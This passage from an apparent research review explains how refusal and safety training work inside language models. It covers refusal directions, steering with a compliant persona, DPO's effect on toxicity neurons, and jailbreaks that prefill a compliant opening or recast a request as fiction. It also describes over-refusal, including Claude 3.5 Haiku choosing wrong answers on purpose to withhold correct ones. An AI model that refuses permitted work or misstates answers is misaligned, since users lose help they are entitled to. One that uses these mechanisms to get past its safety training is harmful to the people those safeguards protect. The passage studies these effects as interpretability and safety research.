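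The detectors may also be rather narrow. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers publish copies saved during training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete before chat training began. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its closest counterpart in the earlier model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with it. (How new refusal is remains open to dispute, since Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that models already refuse a fair amount before chat training.)

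Reblitz-Richardson then swapped larger and larger parts of the moral representation within 42 matched pairs of requests. The effect on the model's moral judgements grew with the size of the swap, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced alone. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral representation. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but lowered the model's moral judgement score only from 0.75 to 0.73. So the part of OLMo-3 that selects refusal appears to depend on a cue for harm, and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. This may not hold generally, because refusal in Llama 3.1 8B did respond to broader moral content.

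### Refusing for no good reason

In the yoga experiment, an experimenter caused a needless refusal by adding a direction, but models also refuse needlessly without this intervention. A model may decline to translate a question about making a poisonous gas, even though translating a question doesn't answer it. It may also decline to say whether a violent sentence is positive or negative in tone. Neither request has a harmful answer for the model to block, but the model still selects a refusal.

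*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared needless refusals with warranted ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction, and removing it reduced the refusal rate for those requests from 68% to 20%. The direction of needless refusals varied with the task. When the model needlessly refused a translation request, its internal representation of the request was much like those of other translation requests and not much like that of a harmful request. On average, the direction of needless refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to that of warranted ones.

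Removing the general refusal direction is therefore a poor way to reduce needless refusals. It reduced warranted refusals more than needless ones. Steering that took the task into account eliminated the needless refusals and preserved more of the warranted ones.

This contrast is less sharp than it may seem. A similarity of 0.41 is at the low end of what Joad and colleagues found between their 11 kinds of refusal, so needless refusals may be one more kind. Zhao and colleagues found that needless refusals looked like warranted ones at the end of the prompt. Both findings can be true if the task accounts for most of the variation between prompts and the decision to refuse accounts for only a little. Maskey and colleagues also trained probes that separated the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, but they note that the two sets of prompts came from different sources, so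 the probes may have relied on the wording.

### A persona that overrides refusal

Even a strong refusal signal doesn't always lead to a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing prompts with instructions to be compliant and prompts with the opposite instructions. They added this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. On 313 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But 56% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise broken, so much of the drop came from replies that neither refused nor properly complied. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69% to 32%.

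The experiments suggest that the refusal signal forms first and the persona affects whether later layers act on it. The paper's title suggests nearly the reverse, that the character is set first and the refusal decision comes after. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona, raised Llama's refusals only to 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22, after the persona, raised them to 43%.

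Zhong and Li also removed the persona direction after adding it at layer 20. Removing it at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%, but this simply cancels the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, because two more layers had run with the persona in place. This still brought refusals back to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. When the persona direction was removed at layer 24, the refusal rate was 49.8%. Much of the persona's effect on refusal therefore seems to arise after layer 22.

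However, the experiment could not have found an earlier effect, because the persona was absent before layer 20. In ordinary use, an instruction to play a character is in the prompt from the start and could also affect the detection of harm. The compliant persona is also nearly unrelated to the direction for the model's usual assistant character (cosine similarity 0.10). The study shows that one artificial persona can override refusal, but not that refusal depends on the usual assistant character.

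The persona and refusal directions are far from opposite (−0.18), so the persona direction does more than cancel the refusal direction. It could be selecting compliance or stopping later layers from responding to the refusal signal.

### Blocking the way to the right answer

The clearest case of blocking comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and the model often withheld the right answer by choosing the wrong option.

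An accuracy of 48.1% is about what we would get by tossing a coin. If the statement had made the model select the wrong answer, accuracy should have fallen towards zero. A score near 50% is more like what we would expect if something hid the right answer and left the model to guess. (The average alone doesn't prove this, because the model could be reliably wrong on half of the questions and unaffected on the rest.)

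Goel, Gurnee and colleagues considered three explanations, one of which was that the statement changes which answer the model represents as correct. They checked this with a feature that normally marks the correct answer. The feature weakened under the threat of harm, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one.

Another possible explanation, a late switch of the letter, doesn't fit how Claude's attention heads behaved. Some of these heads find the correct option and bring its letter forward to the end of the prompt. If a later part, such as the last feed-forward layer, had then switched the letter, the heads would still have attended more to the right answer. Instead, they often attended more to the wrong one, so the wrong letter had already come forward before any late layer could act.

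The remaining possibility was interference with the heads' attention, which depends on how well a head's query matches each position's key. Normally, a query feature that signals the need for an answer matches the correct-answer feature in the key, which raises the attention score. Under the threat of harm, a second pair of features lowers it. The query contains a feature that Goel, Gurnee and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", which on ordinary text is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, and the keys contain features for harm. The interaction between them was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs of features.

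With made-up numbers for a single head, the effect might look like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from looking for the correct answer | 3 | 1 |
| Change caused by harm features | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of attention, no threat | 88% | 12% |
| Share of attention, with threat | 50% | 50% |

The refuse-and-redirect feature lowers attention to text that the model represents as harmful, which in these questions tends to include the right answer. It hardly interacted with the correct-answer feature itself, so it isn't triggered by an answer being correct.

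Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. Changing only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature interferes by changing what those heads attend to. This counts as suppression because the measured interaction lowers attention scores.

The harm features were harder to control. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues had identified one, but weakening it on the right answer didn't reliably restore accuracy, perhaps because several such features contribute. Strengthening it on the *wrong* answer restored accuracy to 81%. This fits the table, where taking another 2 points from the wrong answer would return the right one to 88% of the attention.

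Before chat training, the model scored 100% with or without the threat, so later training must have either created this mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms and wanted a diagnosis, and when someone asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. Anthropic's team presents all these findings as preliminary. The threat test is also a special case because a question with only two options leaves the model little room to redirect anyone.

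Multiple-choice questions can also weaken refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) disabled attention heads that select the answer's letter in Llama 3.1 8B, and refusal partly returned.

### Does less refusal mean a better reply?

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is usually expressing distress, not asking for anything harmful, and a refusal may leave that person without support. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined how models reply to such messages, using posts from three social media datasets.

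A refusal direction computed from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm, still predicted which posts on those subjects the models would decline to engage with. Removing the direction reduced these refusals, so the models appear to decline to engage with people in distress partly through the same mechanism they use to decline harmful requests.

The replies didn't get better, however. Another language model checked each one against a list of 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing uncritically. For posts from a Reddit forum on suicide, the shares of replies that declined to engage and of replies with at least one fault were as follows:

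| | Phi-4-mini, declined | Phi-4-mini, faulty | Llama 3.1 8B, declined | Llama 3.1 8B, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.3% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
| Labels and clinicians' guidance in the prompt | 1.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The sample deliberately includes many posts the models had declined, so the figures in the top row are higher than usual. Removing the direction raised the share of faulty replies in five of the six comparisons across two models and three collections, and left it unchanged in the other. The models also acknowledged the risk of suicide less often.

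Clinicians helped write the guidance, which described how to acknowledge the person's distress, ask about immediate safety and help them reach support. When the models received only labels describing what a post expressed, the share of faulty replies to the Reddit posts rose in four of eight models and fell significantly in none.

As with a forbidden word, removing one response leaves the model with its next option, which may be worse. The guidance gave the models a good response to select. In Phi-4-mini, it also weakened the refusal signal, so the researchers restored the amount it had removed. After that, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of the replies were faulty, compared with 44.7% without the guidance. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the weaker refusal signal.

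These results depend on a language model's judgement of the replies, and fewer faults on a checklist don't necessarily mean that a person in crisis would be better off.

### Where refusal acts

Most of this evidence concerns the whole response, meaning whether a model declines or answers. The refusal direction, the cones, the 11 kinds of refusal and the needless refusals all fit selection better than suppression. The persona experiment also concerns the whole response, but there refusal is the option the model doesn't choose. In the study of replies to suicidal thoughts, weakening the signal for declining did little to determine what the model selected instead.

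The harm-pressure study examines what attention heads read, and its evidence favours suppression. It is unclear whether this also happens when Claude writes a free reply, though the symptom and invoice cases suggest it might. If so, one feature could help select a safer reply and also keep the heads from reading what a harmful one would need, so refusal would involve both selection and suppression.

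Much less is known about the scores of individual tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used the logit lens to follow 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". At layer 18 of 28, neither "sorry" nor the word that completes the refusal, such as "cannot", ranked first. They did so only in later layers. This doesn't show where the model commits to refusing, and a change in rank can't show whether the scores of the refusal words rose or the scores of words that would begin an answer fell.

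Researchers could help settle this by removing the refusal direction on harmful requests and reporting the centred logits separately for words that open a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and words that open an answer, such as "Here".

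## Does safety training turn bad output down or good output up?

We can also look for suppression and selection by comparing a model before and after safety training. Researchers have done this in most detail for toxicity, such as insults, slurs and swearing. Toxicity is easier to trace than refusal because much of it depends on single words, whose scores we can follow through the layers.

Most of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

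### What the training asks for

For each pair, DPO reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log P − log N])

P is the preferred text's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before training. N is the same ratio for the rejected text. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, such as 0.1. The loss falls as the gap between log P and log N widens, and it doesn't depend on either of them separately. With made-up probabilities and β at 0.1, three quite different outcomes give the same loss:

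| | Preferred text | Rejected text | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.693 |
| Preferred text raised | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.626 |
| Rejected text lowered | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.626 |
| Both lowered | 2% | 1% | 97% | 0.626 |

In the last row, the model produces the preferred text a fifth as often as before. It produces something else 97% of the time, and the loss does not constrain what that is.

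*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected replies became much less likely after DPO, even on test prompts. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the drop in the probability of preferred text late in training to a "squeezing effect". A step that lowers one token's probability raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to how likely they already are, so the most likely token gains most. If the rejected text is already very unlikely, lowering its probability further frees almost none for other tokens, so the most likely token's gain has to come from everything else, including the preferred text. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected text that has become very unlikely.

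When the good and bad answers are single tokens, raising one and lowering the other are the same change to the model's final vector. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on the vector's component along the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix. The most direct way to widen the gap is to move the vector along that difference, which also changes other tokens' scores.

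Suppose each row had just two numbers, for how negative and how emphatic a word is. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −2). A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −7 and that of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 5, as the training requires, but the model also becomes more likely to say "Yes", the opposite of what we wanted.

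In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that training real models to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. When they trained OLMo-1B on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. This shift can also be harmless. Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", moved most of its probability from "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

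"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" describes using DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of the models' own replies. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. When the training used only the 5% of pairs whose replies were least alike, judged by the model's internal vectors, refusal rates rose instead. The training pairs therefore need to contrast refusing with answering, because making a bad refusal less likely can make good ones less likely too.

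### Toxic neurons that stop firing

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of what DPO changes inside a model. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2 Medium's final-layer vectors. The probe is a direction in the residual stream, so they could look for neurons whose output vectors point the same way. They collected 128 such vectors, many of which make swear words, insults or sexual terms more likely. Subtracting just one of these vectors at the last layer cut the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

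For DPO, the preferred text was GPT-2's own most likely continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation steered towards toxicity. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic neurons fired less, but their output vectors hardly changed. Tiny changes to many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the patterns that the toxic neurons detect. Lee and colleagues could restore the original toxicity by intervening on a handful of the toxic neurons, so the model had kept the ability to produce toxic text.

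On this account, DPO works by suppression, because it blocks the signal that would lead to a toxic word. The model's new answers fit this explanation. Before training, GPT-2's first choice to follow "You are such a piece of" was a swear word and its second was "work". After training, "work" came first. In two of the paper's three examples, the original second choice became the first, much as Llama 2 answered "Tennis" when it couldn't answer "Football". In the third, "Holy", the new first choice was "cow", which had ranked third behind a swear word and a milder one.

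Three examples are not much evidence, though. The training data also did little to teach GPT-2 to write anything new, since the preferred text was already its most likely output.

### Small shifts in nearly every neuron

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this explanation in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe and set their activations to their post-DPO averages. If DPO worked only by making toxic neurons less active, this should have lowered toxicity as much as DPO did. It produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

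The estimate depends on the method. A workshop version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated that toxic neurons accounted for 31.8% of the reduction, but it measured the neurons' contributions along the probe's direction rather than how toxic the text was.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues looked at all the feed-forward neurons. Each neuron's contribution to toxicity is

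contribution = activation × (output vector · probe direction)

Either factor can be negative, so there are four ways for a neuron's contribution to fall. In the table below, the numbers are made up, and a vector that points towards toxicity counts as +1 and one that points away as −1:

| Output vector | Activation, before and after | Contribution, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (+1) | 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.5, then 0.3 | Adds less toxicity |
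| Toxic (+1) | −0.1, then −0.3 | −0.1, then −0.3 | Subtracts more |
| Anti-toxic (−1) | 0.5, then 0.7 | −0.5, then −0.7 | Subtracts more |
| Anti-toxic (−1) | −0.3, then −0.1 | 0.3, then 0.1 | Adds less toxicity |

Yang and colleagues describe the neurons with toxic vectors as reducing toxicity and those with anti-toxic vectors as promoting its opposite. They patched the groups into the original models one after another, which gave these toxicity scores (from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used):

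| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Neurons that add less patched | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Neurons that move the other way patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

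In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did, probably because the patch leaves out the 42 to 48% of neurons that DPO shifts *towards* toxicity. Patching in only those neurons made every model more toxic, although it also badly damaged GPT-2 Medium's ability to predict ordinary text. DPO's effect is therefore the net result of many small, opposing shifts that mostly cancel out.

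The net reduction generally grows towards the later layers, where suppression neurons are also most common. But the probe comes from the last layer, which could produce some of this trend by itself.

### Does the model promote the opposite of toxicity?

Less toxicity and more anti-toxicity are the same movement along the probe's direction, so we can't tell from the groups' names whether DPO suppresses or selects. The neuron in the last row of the made-up example has an "anti-toxic" vector, but it was adding toxicity because its activation was negative. Raising that activation towards zero reduces the toxicity it adds.

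For the three larger models, the distinction between toxic and anti-toxic vectors is partly a matter of notation. Their neurons are gated, so reversing the signs of both the output vector and one of the two sets of input weights does not change the neuron's behaviour. It turns a toxic vector with a positive activation into an anti-toxic vector with a negative one. The group sizes fit this symmetry. In Mistral, the two groups that add less toxicity make up 29.7% and 29.8% of the neurons whose contribution falls, and the two that subtract more make up 20.3% and 20.2%.

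Comparing neurons that add less toxicity with neurons that subtract more is more informative. Patching only those that add less produced 81% of the four-group effect in GPT-2 Medium, 66% in Gemma and 54% in Mistral, but just 14% in Llama. These shares might change if the groups were patched in a different order. Still, in three of the four models, most of the effect seems to come from neurons promoting toxic text less.

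Even the neurons that subtract more may be suppressing toxic words. When Yang and colleagues reversed the signs of some anti-toxic vectors, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly swear words and insults, so the original vectors lower the scores of those words when the neurons fire. To show that the neurons also promote something better, we would need to know which words they raise and whether those words replace the toxic ones.

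The four groups may also result largely from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. They chose neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. Since the output vectors barely changed, a selected neuron's activation almost had to fall if its vector was toxic and rise if its vector was anti-toxic. Across all neurons, the size and direction of the shift had almost no correlation with how toxic the neuron's vector was. Random shifts would also leave about half of the neurons contributing less toxicity, and patching in only that half could well make the text less toxic.

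Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Without using anything from DPO, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity, and this matched or beat DPO in all four models. A slight, coordinated movement away from the probe's direction is evidently enough to match DPO, so the success of the four-group patch doesn't show that training created four special groups.

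The groups also depend on treating toxicity as one direction. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, roughly for strong swearing, mild insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of output vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, close to the 75% expected if each vector's three signs were random. Most neurons therefore seem to have no consistent relation to toxicity, so it is hard to say that they promote its opposite.

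The evidence so far favours suppression, spread thinly across much of the network. It doesn't rule out selection, because neither study reports how the centred logits of toxic words and their replacements changed. Models can also keep representing toxicity after they produce less of it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO guided by a set of ten probes lowered the rate of toxic output from 0.23 to about 0.15, but newly trained probes could still separate toxic from non-toxic text almost perfectly.

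### Other training methods and harmful requests

In DPO, raising the probability of good text and lowering the probability of bad text can matter at different times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated these two parts of the training update. At intervals during training for general helpfulness, they measured whether each part made the finished model's answers more likely. On prompts like those in the training data, the part that raises preferred text accounted for most of the effect. On related prompts from another dataset, that part contributed more early in training, and the part that lowers rejected text contributed more later.

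They found a different pattern in PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that score answers the model writes during training. Making high-scoring answers more likely moved the model towards its final answers, while making low-scoring ones less likely moved it away, perhaps keeping other answers possible. These results describe the pressures during training, which needn't match the mechanism in the finished model. For example, a training step could make preferred text more likely by suppressing neurons that favour other text.

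The internal changes also vary by method and model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on three small models, using general preference data. One method, ORPO, sharply weakened a feature they tracked in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B but not in SmolLM3 3B. This looks like suppression but may just be a sign of damage, because ORPO also cut Llama's score on a general test from 6.33 to 2.12. DPO mostly kept the original features but changed the directions of some. The study didn't patch or remove any components, so it can't show which changes affected the models' answers.

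*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), the closest parallel to the toxicity work for safety more broadly, compares versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma before and after DPO. Patching in the roughly 20,000 neurons whose activations had changed most, between 3 and 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety gain. Random sets of the same size and spread across layers did significantly worse. The safety gain therefore depends on far more neurons than the 256 in the toxicity test. The patch includes every kind of change in those neurons, so they could be making safe replies more likely, harmful ones less likely, or both.

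## Why does refusal fail once an answer has begun or a request is reframed?

A chat model that has begun to answer a harmful request often carries on, even if it would normally have refused. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, attribute this to "shallow safety alignment", in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. After those tokens, the training has little effect on what the model writes. They argue that several kinds of jailbreak work by getting the model past this point.

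### How deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a version of GPT-3.5 that had lost its safety training. They fed these answers, token by token, to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and to their base models, which had no chat or safety training. At each position, they measured how much the chat model's predictions for the next token differed from the base model's. For both pairs, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, when the chat model predicted much the same words as its base model.

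They also tested the reverse case by making Llama 2's base model begin its replies with a typical refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". The share of requests that produced harmful output fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Base models can therefore already finish a refusal that someone else has started, so safety training can make a model look safe just by selecting the opening words.

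The probability of a whole reply shows why this is fragile:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose a model begins a harmful reply 50% of the time and, once it has begun, completes it 80% of the time, so it produces the whole reply 40% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second alone, the model produces the whole reply less than once in a thousand attempts. But if the opening is already there, the model still completes the reply 80% of the time. In the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as more of a harmful answer was supplied in advance.

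Qi and colleagues describe safety training both as promoting refusal openings and as suppressing the first tokens of harmful answers. Their comparison can't distinguish the two because it measures only how far the probabilities moved. But the base-model result favours selection, because a base model has no safety training that could suppress harmful text, yet it mostly stays harmless once a refusal has begun.

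### Why later tokens learn so little

One reason is that models get little training in stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

Other explanations concern the training signal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that this signal weakens over the course of a reply. Because later tokens depend on earlier positions, training corrects the model's computation at an early position using many later predictions as well as that position's own. A late position receives far fewer corrections. Young (2026) proves a related result in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, that the signal vanishes beyond the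 point where a reply's harmfulness has been decided.

To find where training was incomplete, Bach and colleagues looked for tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful ones. Some such tokens must always exist, because each model's probabilities add up to one, so finding them doesn't show that training was unfinished. There is better evidence that they matter from an experiment in which Bach and colleagues lowered these tokens' scores at every step. The share of harmful replies after a compliant opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Building the change into the model through training cut the success of attacks by 48 to 98%. Both remedies work by suppression, but they don't test whether a weakening signal caused the problem.

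*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. After "I cannot", the base model already gives the rest of a refusal high probability, so training on the rest changes the model little. In ordinary training on example text, the upward push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 5% therefore gets a push 19 times as large as one at 95%.

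The proof assumes that p gets close to 1 later in the reply. In the two Llama base models measured, it levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave about half of the maximum push. Predictability can therefore explain why the model learns less at later tokens, but probably not why it learns so little there about stopping a harmful answer. The gap in the training data seems more important for that.

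### Training a model to turn back

If the gap in the data is the main problem, training on examples of recovery should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 replies that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary refusals and harmless conversations and trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on the mixture. Before this training, the model produced harmful output 42 to 57% of the time when given harmful openings of various lengths. Afterwards it did so 3 to 5% of the time, and its general abilities had hardly changed.

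The training also helped against attacks that use optimised text in the prompt to make the model write a compliant opening itself. Their success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

Lyu and colleagues found one reason why it isn't sufficient. A model can begin with a proper refusal and still go on to give a harmful answer if harmful text appears partway through. They compared three kinds of further training on Llama 2 7B Chat, using harmful passages of four lengths:

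| Further training | Harmful output, passage at the start | Harmful output, passage partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text anywhere | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The first two rows support the data explanation, because the target refusals were the same and only the text before them differed. The last column shows that a model learns to recover mainly in the kinds of places where it was trained to do so. Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper alignment helps but is incomplete as a goal, and that training should also teach a model to stop producing harmful content wherever in the reply it begins.

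Ordinary safety training still has this weakness in 2026. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports that in models fine-tuned on refusals, the attack success rate rose once the reply no longer began with a refusal, from about 6% to 65% in Gemma 2 2B and from 3% to 43% in Llama 3.1 8B. Training the models to adopt a safe role led to much smaller increases in most of the models tested. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in stages and measured how strongly the model suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

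Models that write out their reasoning can also start that reasoning badly. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore gives half of its training examples a flawed start to the reasoning, unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model has to correct both kinds of flawed start, so it can't succeed just by refusing more often.

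In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies, so the decision still comes early but is no longer made in the reply's opening words. Training changes the model's predictions most around that decision and hardly at all by the end of the reply. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, so the reply still largely follows from an early selection.

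### Does a compliant opening defeat a suppressor?

Safety training might have given chat models a mechanism that suppresses harmful text, which a compliant opening disables. Or it might only have made refusal the most likely response, and a compliant opening could prevent refusal simply because language models continue text that has been started. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

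When the reply began with a compliant opening, this model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A probe at the end of the request gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests the model now answered, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The opening couldn't have changed these scores, because a transformer processes the request before it reaches the reply. The model therefore complied despite a strong harm signal. With a weaker opening, which left some refusals in place, the model was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. This means the signal still had some effect on refusal, but the stronger opening overrode it.

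The model also continues to recognize harm as it writes its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this recognition grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. It is easy to detect at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, even when they are inserted partway through the reply, but much harder to detect at the words of the reply itself.

Kwon next tested where the opening takes effect by adding the harm direction back at different positions in the reply, which here means the opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half, which ends about seven tokens after the opening, restored refusal for 42% of requests, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal for only 6%, even at double strength. The early positions where it worked agree well with the few tokens that Qi and colleagues identified.

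The harm direction restored only some refusals, and random directions also restored some. A fuller correction worked better. Kwon took the average difference between the model's internal states when it refused and when it complied, and added that difference to its states early in the reply. On new requests, this restored refusal 74% of the time, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

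The most informative experiment cut the link between the opening and what follows. Kwon stopped the early tokens of the reply from attending to the opening and measured how often harmful content still appeared. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. Base models took the same test:

| Qwen2.5 model | Nothing cut | Link to the opening cut | Same amount cut elsewhere |
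|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The link matters about as much in a base model, which has no suppressor from safety training. If the opening worked by disabling such a suppressor, the link should matter much less there. The opening therefore seems to sustain a harmful answer the way any text sustains its own continuation, and the refusal it overrides looks like a selected response.

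Cutting the link frees some of the probability that had gone to the harmful continuation, and chat training increases how much of it goes to refusal words. On Kwon's measure of this shift, the chat model scored 0.24 and the base model 0.03. Kwon can't tell whether a refusal mechanism is recovering from suppression or refusal is simply the chat model's next choice. The effect is also too weak to restore most refusals, since cutting the link raised the chat model's refusal rate only from 3% to 24%.

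The study has one author, and most of its models have under 4 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model also complied despite a strong harm reading, but in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting the link didn't clearly restore refusals. The base-model test also doesn't show whether chat models suppress harmful text during an ordinary refusal, when no compliant opening is competing.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found signs of the same contest in individual attention heads. They studied a jailbreak that leads a model to continue a text instead of responding to a request. They called a head a safety head if removing it made the jailbreak succeed more often, and a continuation head if removing it made the jailbreak succeed less often. On one set of requests, the jailbreak worked 58% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. Strengthening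 three safety heads cut this to 16%, and strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

The directions of these effects are unsurprising, given how Deng and colleagues sorted the heads, but the effects are large for three heads out of 1,024. Two groups that each raised the score of a different response would produce the same result, so the effects don't show that continuation heads suppress safety heads. This alternative explanation would also fit Kwon's finding that a base model continues the opening in much the same way.

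### Reframing the request

Reframing a request as fiction or as a lesson changes the text in which the model has to recognise harm, whereas a compliant opening leaves the request unchanged. Swain and Dutta (2026) propose in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that the new framing activates features, such as ones for stories, that suppress features the model needs to refuse.

Swain and Dutta used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but break down what a feed-forward layer computes. About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, and most tools ignore them. But a feature can be inactive either because nothing in the prompt calls for it or because other features are suppressing it. To tell the difference, Swain and Dutta measured how strongly the residual stream matched the pattern the feature detects and how strongly other active features suppressed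 it.

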